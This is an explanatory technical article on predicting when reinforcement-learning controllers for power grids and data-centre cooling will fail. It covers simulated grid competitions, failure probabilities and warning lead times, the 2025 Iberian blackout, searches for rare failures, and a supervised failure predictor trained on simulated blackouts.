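# Predicting the failure of reinforcement-learning controllers in critical infrastructure

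## Reinforcement-learning controllers in infrastructure and the case for a failure predictor

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the program receives a number, called the reward, and training pushes it towards decisions that bring more reward over time. A program trained this way can serve as a controller, which reads the state of a physical system and chooses or proposes what to do next. Google announced in 2018 that an RL controller was running the cooling of several data centres. A Japanese chemical plant has used one on a distillation column since 2022, and researchers have built many more for simulated power grids.

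Any such controller will sometimes fail. A failure predictor is a separate program that runs alongside the controller and estimates how likely it is that the controller will fail within a set time. It is meant to warn early enough for a person or a backup system to prevent the failure.

### How a controller learns and then runs

At each time step of training, the controller observes the state of its surroundings (on a power grid, for example, the flow on each line and the output of each generator), takes an action, and receives a reward and the next state. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards in an environment that the controller does not know beforehand. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from what it observes.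 In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

The sum usually has a discount in it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a number slightly below 1. Training maximises the average of this sum over random outcomes. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts five minutes, a reward one day ahead counts for about a twentieth of the same reward now. The controller therefore learns to maximise an average that gives more weight to near-term rewards, and both the averaging and the weighting matter for failure.

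Few operators would allow trial and error on a live plant. In Meta's data centres, for example, a single miscalculation could cause a loss of power (Meta, 2022). Engineers therefore train the policy in a simulator, or on records of how the plant ran under its old controls, and then connect it to the real system. From then on the policy turns observations into actions, typically every few minutes.

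This arrangement produces no warning of failure. The network outputs an action whether the state is easy or hopeless. Some RL methods also learn a value function, which estimates the discounted reward still to come, and a low value is a hint of trouble. But the reward often combines terms such as energy losses and the cost of adjusting generators, so a low value may reflect high operating costs rather than a coming blackout.

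### The running example: a simulated transmission grid

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to the areas that consume it. Its lines meet at substations. Each line has a thermal limit on its current, because too much current heats the line until it sags towards the ground or damages nearby equipment. Line loading is the current divided by that limit, so a line with a loading above 1 is overloaded.

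Operators cannot choose which lines carry power, because physics spreads the flow over all the lines in service. When one line drops out, its share moves to the others. If two identical parallel lines each have a loading of 0.6 and one disconnects, the loading on the other rises to 1.2. If that line also disconnects, the flow moves to lines further away and may overload them in turn, a process called a cascade.

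An operator can relieve an overload in two main ways. The first is redispatching, which means paying some generators to produce more and others less. The second is changing the grid's topology, or pattern of connections, by switching a line on or off or by splitting a substation so that lines which met at one point now meet at two. Topology changes cost almost nothing, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) point out in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. But on one grid of 36 substations, a controller has roughly 65,000 of them to choose from at a single step. Conventional optimisation struggles with that many options, especially when each choice limits later ones, and this is the main argument for trying RL.

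In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE started a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), for which it provides a free simulator called Grid2Op. Each simulated run is called a scenario and advances in five-minute steps, so a week takes 2,016 steps. At each step demand and generation change, and by default the controller may alter one substation and one line. It then cannot alter the same substation or line again for a number of steps, called a cooldown. If a line stays overloaded for too long, the simulator disconnects it, and the controller has to wait before reconnecting it. The scenario ends as soon as any consumer or generator loses its connection to the grid. Papers on Grid2Op call this a game over or a blackout, even if only one is cut off.

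Grid2Op also omits parts of real grid operation. In the competitions, the simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so even a controller with a perfect score has never had to manage either. The basic rules do not require the grid to survive the unexpected loss of a line, which real operators plan for at all times (the N-1 standard). In 2020, RTE's organisers narrowed this gap by adding a simulated opponent that attacks lines.

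The competitions ran until 2023. The grids grew from 14 substations to 118, the share of wind and solar power rose, and in 2021 the controller also had to raise an alarm when it needed a human. Pure RL is rare among the leading entries. Van der Sar and colleagues count only one, from 2019, that did not simulate candidate actions before choosing one. Most also use fixed rules, such as doing nothing while every line is below some loading, reconnecting a line that has dropped out, and returning to the standard topology when the grid is calm. In 2022 the second- and third-place entries used no learning, and the runners-up had tried RL but could not get better results from it. The controllers in this literature are therefore usually a combination of neural network, rules and short simulations, and a predictor has to forecast the failure of the whole combination.

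### Why a good average does not show when the controller will fail

Van der Sar and colleagues describe a controller from 2021 that completed 96.5% of its week-long scenarios on a 14-substation grid. That is a fine research result, but for an operator it would mean a blackout in about one week out of 29, or nearly two a year, if real weeks were like the simulated ones.

Newer results are better but harder to interpret. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested controllers modelled on AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches through simulated sequences of moves before choosing one. Each scenario lasted four weeks (8,064 steps), again on 14 substations. The best version survived 98.43% of that time on average. A controller that did nothing survived 10.5%, and one plain RL method survived only 1.1%.

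The 98.43% is a share of steps and does not give the share of scenarios that ended in a blackout. The mean was 7,937 steps out of 8,064, an average shortfall of 127 steps, or ten and a half hours. The standard deviation was 515 steps, far too large for every scenario to have ended just a few hours early. The mean and spread would be about the same if roughly one scenario in 17 had blacked out nearly eight days before the end and all the others had finished. Other mixes would fit too, and an operator would care which was true. The score is also on the high side because it takes the best point of each of four training runs.

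Even the full list of results would show only how often this controller fails. An operator deciding whether to leave it in charge for the evening needs information about that particular evening. Better average performance would not provide it, because a policy can raise its average by doing slightly better on a thousand ordinary afternoons while getting worse on a rare bad one. The test scenarios also usually resemble the training scenarios, whereas the real grid will sooner or later produce a day that resembles neither (a difference called distribution shift). And the better the controller, the fewer failures there are from which to learn what its failures look like.

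### Where RL controls real plant, and where it does not

Among the infrastructure uses of reinforcement learning, data centre cooling is the furthest along. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in multiple Google data centres, under staff supervision. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and sent back new settings. Previously, it had only made recommendations, and managers had decided whether to follow them (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). The operators asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort. A controller that a company promises will only advise may therefore later be given direct control.

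*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments, not permanent installations, at two commercial facilities, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The experiments used an RL algorithm that the paper describes as similar to the one in Google's data centres. They found energy savings of about 9% and 13%, and one of their methods was to alternate the RL and conventional controllers daily. The 2018 announcement is the last first-hand account of how Google's own system operates, and it cannot show whether the system still runs in that form.

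Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that an RL policy has controlled the air supply in one pilot region since 2021, using a fifth less fan energy and keeping temperatures within the permitted range. In September 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres. Zhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that their controller ran for 2,000 hours in a large production data centre without violating a safety limit. They trained it on historical records because, in their view, policies trained in a simulator are hardly deployable in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, at least for a company with a detailed physical model of its own buildings. Their claim that most data centres still use conventional controllers tuned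 by hand is better supported.

The most recent claim comes from Phaidra (2026), a company that sells cooling control. It announced in March that its RL agent was controlling the coolant units of liquid-cooled AI servers in production, and that CoreWeave, which rents out such servers, was extending the agent across its liquid-cooled fleet.

The chemical plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, and the controller comes from the automation company Yokogawa. The controller operates two valves on a column that separates butadiene, a job that conventional automation had not managed and that operators had done by hand. The two companies trained it on a plant simulator, then had operators enter its outputs themselves, and in January 2022 gave it direct control for 35 days. ENEOS formally adopted it after a field test of almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023), and it is still in use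 according to an undated company page, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. According to the same page, several operators telephoned a manager during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could not tell an unfamiliar good move from the start of a failure. Nothing went wrong, and the plant's staff now put the controller's reliability at 100%.

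Most of these accounts come from companies with an interest in the product. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the industry's savings figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. The accounts report clean safety records, some of them short (2,000 hours is about twelve weeks). Such records are nearly useless for building a failure predictor, which needs failures to learn from or at least to test against.

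Failures are plentiful in simulated grids. Van der Sar and colleagues survey controllers that run in simulation, and they present RL as a possible aid to human operators. The European project AI4REALNET takes the same approach to power grids, railways and air traffic. Its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes AI that complements and augments the people who run these networks. The project develops and tests its methods in simulated environments, but it also plans to go beyond advice to autonomous systems under human supervision.

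### Four kinds of monitoring

An operator who asks for "monitoring" of an RL controller could get any of four quite different things.

Predictive maintenance uses signs such as a transformer running hot or a pump starting to vibrate to estimate when equipment will break. It monitors the hardware, but a controller can black out a grid even when every component is working properly.

Anomaly detection flags data unlike the controller's training data. This comes closer to predicting failure, but unusual conditions are not necessarily the ones in which the controller fails. A public holiday with very low demand may be unlike anything in the training data yet easy to manage, while the controller may fail on an ordinary winter evening.

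An action filter blocks individual unsafe actions. Luo and colleagues built one into their controller, which discards any action that its model predicts will break a limit, and Google's local control systems checked every instruction before carrying it out. Filters may be all that an operator needs for some dangers, but they can miss trouble that builds up over many steps. For example, a controller in Grid2Op might make three topology changes in a quarter of an hour, each of which lowers the highest line loading and passes the filter. Together, the changes could leave the grid unable to carry the evening peak, and the cooldowns could prevent the controller from undoing them in time. Filters also can't help when a controller fails to act, because there is no action to block.

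Failure prediction, the subject here, estimates a particular probability:

P(failure within the next H steps | the present state, with this controller left in charge)

H is the horizon, and for now "failure" can mean the blackout that ends a scenario. The condition at the end separates this probability from a general measure of danger. A line loading of 1.05 is alarming, but if this controller nearly always cures such overloads within two steps, the probability of failure is low. The probability may be much higher on a grid with no line above 0.85 if this controller tends to mishandle the next two hours. With a different controller, the probability changes even though the grid is the same. An anomaly score or a line loading may be a useful input to the estimate, but neither can replace it.

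### The two claims to be tested

The case for a failure predictor rests on two claims, one of which is that an RL controller's failures can be predicted in time. Researchers test this claim by running the controller through many scenarios and leaving it in charge even when the predictor warns of a failure. They count the failures that came with an early enough warning, the failures that did not, and the warnings that were not followed by a failure.

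The second claim, that the prediction makes operation safer, does not follow from the first. A predictor could correctly warn of every blackout an hour ahead and still prevent none, if by then nobody could save the grid. The operator might get thirty warnings a day and stop reading them. Or the backup might perform even worse than the RL controller in the states where the RL controller is weak, so that every handover adds risk. Testing this claim takes a different experiment, which runs the same scenarios with the controller alone and again with the predictor and whatever acts on its warnings added, then compares the blackouts. A mediocre predictor could do well in that comparison if the backup is good and a needless handover does little harm.

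## Defining failure, the warning time needed and the examples to learn from

Before anyone can count good and bad warnings, the operator has to decide what qualifies as a failure and how far ahead the predictor must forecast. Both choices change the number the predictor gives.

### The probability to predict

A computer must be able to check the definition of failure, because researchers will need to classify thousands of runs. Grid2Op's game-over rule meets this condition. The operator of a cooling plant might choose "air entering any server above 32 °C for more than five minutes", which a program can check only if it has past readings as well as the present one. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) allows for such rules by defining safety over the whole path that a system has followed.

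Counting every overload as a failure provides plenty of examples, but most warnings will then be about overloads the controller would have corrected. If only a national blackout counts, almost no examples remain to learn from. The Grid2Op rule also treats losing one consumer the same as losing all of them. Risk usually means probability times impact, as Skurka and colleagues note, so an operator who cares how many consumers are lost has to account for impact separately.

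Write F(s, h) for the probability that the system fails within h steps if it is now in state s and a given policy stays in charge. Three rules fix its value:

F(s, h) = 1, if s is a failed state

F(s, 0) = 0, if s is any other state

F(s, h) = Σ P(s′ | s) · F(s′, h − 1), in all other cases

P(s′ | s) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the action the policy chooses in s and random variation in weather, demand and breakdowns. The sum runs over every possible next state. With five-minute steps, the risk over the next hour is the average of the risks over the remaining 55 minutes from each next state, weighted by the probability of that state. Once a system fails, it counts as failed permanently, even if the temperature comes back down.

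This is an undiscounted value function like those in the previous section, but with the reward replaced by 1 for a failure, so it no longer includes the costs of energy and generation.

A small example shows how the policy affects the risk of failure. A grid can be calm, strained or blacked out. Two controllers behave identically while the grid is calm, and at each step it stays calm with probability 0.9 or becomes strained with probability 0.1. Once the grid is strained, controller A restores calm with probability 0.7, leaves the grid strained with probability 0.2 and blacks it out with probability 0.1. For controller B, these probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

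With one step to go, the risk in the strained state is 0.1 under A. With two steps to go it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12. Repeating the calculation gives the rest.

| Steps to go | A, calm | A, strained | B, calm | B, strained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.069 | 0.477 |

The same strained grid has a 13% chance of blacking out within three steps under A and a 48% chance under B. Even the calm grid is about three times as likely to black out under B, because B will handle any later strain badly, although the two controllers do the same thing while the grid is calm. A predictor trained on one controller's failures therefore gives wrong probabilities for another, and a software update may change a controller enough to cause the same problem.

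The horizon matters just as much. Over a full day of 288 steps, controller A has a 96% chance of blacking out this extremely fragile grid from the calm state and a 97% chance from the strained one. These probabilities are correct but useless for warning, because an alarm based on them would always be on. A good horizon is long enough for someone to act and short enough that the present state still noticeably affects the chance of failure.

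A real predictor also has to work from measurements, and different states can produce the same measurements, so the best it can do is average the risk over those states. If the readings come from a calm grid 80% of the time and from a strained one 20% of the time, the three-step risk under A is 0.8 × 0.021 + 0.2 × 0.131, or 4.3%. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor that reports this average the ideal monitor (under the usual squared-error measure of accuracy). They call a monitor cautious if it never reports less than this average. They build cautious monitors by giving each transition probability a range instead of a single value and reporting the highest risk that any model within the ranges allows. If the share of strained states could be as high as 40%, a cautious monitor would report 6.5%. The guarantee holds only if the true system lies within the ranges, and cautious monitors raise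 more false alarms.

### How much warning is enough

A warning is in time if it leaves enough time to notify the person in charge, diagnose the problem, decide what to do, carry it out and let the plant respond. Lead time starts at the warning, so it doesn't include detection, but slow detection shortens it by delaying the warning.

The table below adds up such a budget for three cases. The minutes are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and every control room would have to measure its own.

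| Stage (minutes) | Line overload, cured by switching | Line overload, cured by redispatch | Cooling failure, cured by a standby chiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Notify | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diagnose | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Decide | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant response | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 11.5 | 21.5 | 14.5 |

Suppose that protection equipment disconnects the overloaded line after 15 minutes. An operator who waits for the overload to appear can still prevent the disconnection by switching, with three and a half minutes to spare, but redispatch comes six and a half minutes too late because generators take time to change their output. If redispatch is the only remedy, the predictor has to recognise the danger before the overload begins. Cases like this justify a predictor, whereas an ordinary overload alarm would be nearly enough where switching is possible.

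The time available to a cooling plant depends on how much cold it has stored and how large the controller's error is. Suppose a data hall produces one megawatt of heat and has ten cubic metres of chilled water in its pipes and tank. Warming that water by 10 °C takes about 419 megajoules. If cooling stops altogether, the hall uses up this reserve in seven minutes. If the RL controller chooses settings that remove 10% too little heat, the reserve lasts 70 minutes. The standby chiller needs 14.5 minutes, which is too long in the first case but leaves ample time in the second. The air in the room and the metal of the servers add some time to both cases, but the reserve still lasts about ten times as long in the second.

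For power grids, the organisers of the 2021 L2RPN competition chose alarms 10 to 60 minutes before a failure. This suits slow overloads, but some failures happen much faster.

### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. No AI system caused the blackout, which ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that cut their output or disconnected. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, had a panel of 49 experts work on the case for most of a year. The blackout is a useful example here because it is unusually well documented and shows how little time some failures leave for a response.

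Voltages rose during the blackout in Spain, whereas engineers usually picture a voltage collapse as voltages sinking until the grid cannot hold them. Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The high voltage then made other generators disconnect, so even less reactive power was absorbed. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

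The times below come from ENTSO-E's list of disconnections and, for the earlier events, from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the same investigation. The last column shows the time remaining until 12:33:19, when the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.

| Event | Time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| First strong oscillation | 12:03 | 30 minutes |
| Second strong oscillation | 12:19 | 14 minutes |
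| Voltages start their final climb | 12:32:00 | 79 seconds |
| Generation of 355 MW disconnects in Granada | 12:32:57 | 22 seconds |
| Generation of 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz | 12:33:16 | 3 seconds |

Five seconds later, at 12:33:24, the last link to France went and the system collapsed.

*The Iberian blackout* (Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos, 2025) reports that the Spanish operator ordered more conventional generation in the south at about 12:26. The gas plant it chose needed an hour and a half to start, according to the operator's own report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (REE, 2025). To have the plant running when the final climb began, the operator would have had to order it by about 11:00, an hour before the first strong oscillation.

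Shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) were a faster option, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to switch on the rest by hand. ENTSO-E also reports that automatic load shedding, which disconnects consumers to save the rest of the grid, worked as planned in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting consumers raises the voltage, so here it spread the problem, as REE acknowledges. The person or system receiving a warning would therefore have needed to know what kind of blackout was likely, not just that one was.

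The failure would also have been hard to detect. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, says that the decision-support programs in control rooms typically run every five or ten minutes, or when something triggers them. The final voltage climb took less than a minute and a half. A controller with Grid2Op's five-minute step would have received at most one reading during it. Grid2Op also leaves voltage to the simulator, so neither a controller nor a predictor trained there could have learned this failure.

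Sources disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the failure earlier. REE maintains that at 12:00 nothing "could have remotely predicted the events that followed". EPRI disagrees because voltages had swung widely and risen into the emergency range during the morning, and it treats such swings as a precursor of instability. According to a keynote at the renewable-energy conference ICREPQ, voltage control was already failing on the preceding days. Neither REE nor EPRI is neutral, because REE ran the grid and EPRI's sponsors, Iberdrola and Endesa, own power stations on it.

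Both could be partly right. The government's report, as Ferrandon-Cervantes and Alvarez-Bustos summarise it, also singles out voltage fluctuations on 31 January, 19 March, 22 April and 24 April, and none of those days ended in a national blackout. On this short, hand-picked list, a predictor that raised the alarm over voltage swings would have been right once in five times. It could still be a good predictor, because the true probability of a blackout on each of those days may well have been 20%, and an operator who knew this by mid-morning might gladly have paid for an extra gas plant five times to avoid one national blackout. But although the swings were evidence of a weak grid, nobody could tell from them at what hour it would collapse.

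### Failures with nothing before them

The Iberian blackout built up for at least half an hour before a cascade that lasted seconds. Other failures have no build-up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (Meng, Xu and Zhu, 2025) uses as its introductory example Ecuador's national blackout of 19 June 2024, which began when one transmission line failed and left about 18 million people without power for some three hours. When lightning or an earthquake takes out a line, no pattern in the line loadings precedes the failure, so a predictor based on those loadings cannot predict it.

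The predictor can still estimate how badly the controller would cope. Suppose the chance of losing a certain line in the next hour is 1 in 10,000. On a comfortable evening the controller would fail after 1% of such losses, and on a difficult one after 50%. The overall probability of failure is then one in a million on the first evening and one in 20,000 on the second. No operator would set an alarm at either level, so the fiftyfold difference would go unnoticed.

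The remedy is to also predict the probability of failure if the line trips now. That probability would be 1% on one evening and 50% on the other, and an operator who knew this could, for instance, bring a generator into service in advance. Grid operators already make a similar assessment under the N-1 standard, but this prediction also accounts for whether the particular controller would make good use of the remaining grid.

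### Collecting examples of failure

Real plants provide few examples of failure, and the records of those are poor. Power Magazine reports that even after the Iberian investigation, no one knows why some small wind and solar units disconnected. REE had no high-resolution measurements from the moment of disconnection for two of the substations in Badajoz, so it had to infer the voltages from slower readings and data taken elsewhere.

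So researchers turn to simulation. The simplest method is to run the controller through a great many scenarios and keep the ones in which it fails, and for weak controllers this works well (one such collection, from simulated grids, holds about 40,000 failures). For good controllers the arithmetic is discouraging. If a controller fails in one scenario out of 10,000, the probability of seeing at least one failure in N random runs is

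1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

With 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 runs, which may still yield only one example. A training set of 1,000 failures would take about ten million runs. If each simulated week takes a minute of computing, that is 19 years on one processor or a week on a thousand. One failure in 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years, is not an excessive standard for critical infrastructure.

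An opponent program like the one in the L2RPN competitions speeds up the collection of failure examples, because its attacks on lines cause sudden events that ordinary scenarios lack. Meng and colleagues build their whole simulation from such events. Each step is a new shock, like an earthquake followed by its aftershock, and the RL controller adjusts the generators in between. In 1,000 test episodes on each grid, the controller kept a 14-node grid running 95.5% of the time and a 118-node grid 97.8% of the time, which leaves about 45 and 22 failures to study. But running every generator at half power succeeded 97.0% of the time on the larger grid, so the learned controller added little there.

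Failures that an opponent provokes in simulation occur at an artificial rate. If the opponent disconnects a line every day and 2% of these attacks cause a blackout, the simulated grid fails about once in 50 days. If the real grid loses a line in a similar way once a year, the same controller would fail about once in 50 years. A predictor trained on the simulated runs can learn the 2% blackout rate correctly and still overstate the daily risk several hundredfold.

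### Searching for rare failures

Testers can also search for the ordinary conditions in which the controller is weakest, without adding an opponent to make the world harsher. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this with two simulated tasks in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). In one, an RL controller drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, another controller kept a humanoid figure standing and failed if the figure fell. After about 300,000 training runs, the typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more runs than training did to have a 95% chance of finding even one fall.

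Their solution was a failure predictor that estimated from a run's starting conditions (the shape of the track or the initial posture) how likely the run was to fail. Since the finished controller hardly ever failed, they trained the predictor on earlier versions of the controller, which were still learning and failed often. They also gave the predictor a label for the stage of training, so it could learn both which situations are hard and how failure becomes rarer as the controller improves. The search then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed.

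On the driving task, the typical search found a crash after 5 runs, while random testing needed about 1,000, or 198 times as many. For the humanoid, the search took 33 runs instead of 110,000, roughly 3,100 times fewer. The gain in computing time is smaller because the predictor has to be trained first. For the humanoid, training took 70 minutes and a search then took six, compared with 77 hours of random testing, so the method was 61 times faster with training included.

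They also tried an easier method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This cut the typical humanoid search to about 10,000 runs. In one of the five cases it found no failures, because the controller had learned to handle those starting conditions while staying vulnerable to others. A grid operator who tests a controller only against past incidents could miss failures for the same reason.

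A deliberate search for failures finds them far more often than they occur in reality. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each failure by how common its starting conditions are in reality divided by how common they were in the test. Suppose that 1% of evenings are difficult, and that the controller fails on 1% of those and never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A tester who makes half of 1,000 runs difficult will see about five failures, compared with an average of 0.1 under random testing. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is the correct 1 in 10,000.

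With this method they could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, after 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. This 34-fold reduction is far smaller than the 3,100-fold reduction for finding a single fall, because one weak spot is enough to find a failure but the rate depends on all of them. If the predictor wrongly marks a dangerous condition as safe, the tester will seldom try it and will probably report a rate that is too low. Uesato and colleagues concede this, but argue that a practical amount of random testing would usually have found nothing. For example, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid controller never failed in random testing that ran to some 500,000 episodes, so the tester could not tell which of the 36 was best.

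The method depends on the finished controller failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. This is plausible for a network that has gradually improved, but less so for grid controllers that combine a network with fixed rules and short simulations. If a rule prevents every common kind of blackout, the remaining rare ones may look nothing like those the untrained network caused. Engineers could test the assumption by weakening the finished controller in several ways, such as removing a rule or shortening its simulations, and checking whether the same evenings stay difficult.

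The search predictor is also not ready to serve as a warning system. It makes one prediction at the start of a run, but an operator needs a new estimate every few minutes. The search also uses only the ranking of the predictions, so it would pick the same starting conditions if every prediction were ten times too high. An operator who saw a 20% risk of failure when the true risk was 2% would act wrongly.

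Skurka and colleagues address this gap with a monitor that updates its estimate while the system runs. Their program learns a model of how the system moves between states, checks where the model leaves the monitor's estimate too uncertain, and refines the model there with further simulated runs. They report that, with the same amount of data, their monitors reached a level of safety and accuracy that monitors trained directly on the observations did not. However, the method requires someone to specify in advance which states exist and which can follow which. For a vehicle, an engineer can work this out from the laws of motion. A grid of 118 substations has far too many states to list, so somebody would first have to simplify it without losing the details that lead to blackouts.

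### Labels lost through intervention

Researchers can label a simulated run reliably because they can let the controller continue until it fails or finishes. In live operation, they often can't, because the operator takes over after a warning. If no blackout follows, nobody can tell whether the operator prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

This leaves gaps in the data and can also mislead a predictor. In the earlier example of the three-state grid run by controller A, if a skilled operator takes over whenever the grid is strained and always restores calm, the records will contain no blackout after a strained state. A predictor retrained on those records will put the risk from strain at zero, although the true three-step risk is 13% when the controller is left in charge. The records become more misleading as the operator gets better at preventing blackouts. If the new predictor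 then stops warning and the operator comes to rely on it, the blackouts will return.

Intervention can also distort the data in the other direction, by contributing to a failure. In Spain, the staff's measures against the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage. Labelling the state at 12:19 "led to a blackout" would record the combined effect of the grid and the staff's response. A predictor of what the controller would have done alone needs a label that separates the two.

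An operator can at least record an interrupted episode as unknown instead of safe. Deleting these episodes is almost as bad as mislabelling them, because it removes the ones that looked most dangerous. Statisticians sometimes compensate by giving the remaining cases more weight. If staff intervene in 80% of similar situations, each uninterrupted case counts five times. But this works only if the situations really are similar, and experienced operators tend to intervene because of something the sensors did not record.

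Another way is to leave the controller in charge after some warnings, chosen at random, and see what happens. Few people would accept this for a national grid. It may be reasonable where a failure would do little harm, such as making a batch of product slightly out of specification, or where a reliable automatic limit stops the experiment in time. The staff at the Japanese chemical plant in effect ran this experiment. They learned that the AI's strange valve movements were sound only because they let it continue.

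The remaining option is to simulate what would have happened without the takeover. An engineer can load the state at the moment of the takeover, leave the controller in charge and run the next hours several hundred times with different weather and demand. The share of runs that fail is then used as the missing label. This is probably the best option for slow overloads, where the physics is well understood. It is much less reliable for a case like Badajoz, where the simulation would have to reproduce protection devices that acted within fractions of a second, at voltages that nobody measured directly.

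## Training a predictor on recorded failures

The most direct way to build a failure predictor is supervised learning. Researchers record the state of the grid shortly before each failure and at other moments that no failure followed, then train a model to tell the two apart. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) did this on a simulated grid of 118 substations in *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*. They knew of no earlier work on predicting failures of RL controllers that switch topology. They had more than 150,000 training examples, compared with only 1,440 in the closest study they found.

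### Three controllers and 39,635 failures

The study compares three controllers. The first does nothing. The second, Senior, picks a switching action at a single substation once the highest line loading on the grid reaches 0.95. It also has fixed rules for reconnecting lines and undoing its topology changes. The third, the topology agent, extends Senior by searching for a better arrangement of the whole grid when the highest loading is between 0.85 and 0.95.

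The scenarios come from the 2022 L2RPN competition and use a hypothetical electricity mix for 2050, with only 3% fossil generation. An opponent program attacks power lines. Each controller ran all 1,662 scenarios ten times, for a total of 16,620 runs, using a different random seed each time (a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the opponent's attacks). The do-nothing controller failed in 16,474 runs, Senior in 11,695 and the topology agent in 11,466.

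Even the two learned controllers failed in about 70% of the simulated weeks. The predictor therefore learned from data on controllers that no operator would deploy. The do-nothing controller alone accounted for 42% of the failures.

### What the failures had in common

Before predicting failures, Lehna and colleagues sorted them into types. They compared the grid one step before each failure with its state at the start of the scenario. Each snapshot contains 4,295 variables, which they condensed into 13 summary figures, such as the highest line loading, the number of lines out of service and the number of substations switched since the start. They then used principal component analysis, which combines figures that rise and fall together, to reduce the 13 to six while keeping 85% of the variation.

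K-means clustering then sorted the failures into groups. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each failure to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Five groups fitted the data best.

| Group | Typical state one step before failure | Do-nothing | Senior | Topology agent |
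|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 5.5 substations switched | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 3.9 lines out of service | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Decreased consumption | Consumption below its starting level | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Increased flow on lines | Flows far above their starting level | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Increased generation | Generation far above its starting level | 1% | 1% | 1% |

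The do-nothing controller fails mostly through cascades. The simulator disconnects a line after three consecutive steps of overload, and the controller never reconnects it. The learned controllers reconnect lines automatically, and each has about 1,400 failures of this type, compared with 9,225 for the do-nothing controller. Most of the learned controllers' failures come after they have switched several substations.

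The clusters can't show that the switching caused those failures. The do-nothing controller never switches a substation, yet 1,573 of its failures are in the changed-topology group, so the algorithm evidently groups failures by overall resemblance. The runs in this group also last longest, with a median of 496 steps compared with about half a day for the increased-generation group, and a controller that survives longer has more time to switch substations. Testing whether the switching caused the failures would require rerunning the last hours of these scenarios with the switches undone.

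The simulator's own error messages were no help either. The same message ended between 61% and 69% of the runs in every group.

### From snapshots to a prediction

Lehna and colleagues trained the predictor on snapshots taken one, three and five steps (5, 15 and 25 minutes) before failures. For contrast, they used snapshots in which at least one line was very heavily loaded but the grid lasted more than six more steps. They had discarded every run that a controller completed, so "survival" here seems to mean only that the grid was safe for the next half hour, and the same run may have blacked out later that day.

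The result was 189,395 snapshots. Half were survivals, and each of the three times before failure supplied a sixth.

Choosing survivals with high loading makes it harder for a model to score well just by predicting failure whenever the grid is busy, as it could if the survivals came from quiet nights. But some failures start from low loadings (in at least one case, the highest loading was only 0.61 five minutes before the failure), so the training data may include failures at low loadings and hardly any survivals. The model could then learn to raise false alarms when the grid is calm. An operator could add snapshots of calm grids and retrain the model, or use it only when some line is heavily loaded.

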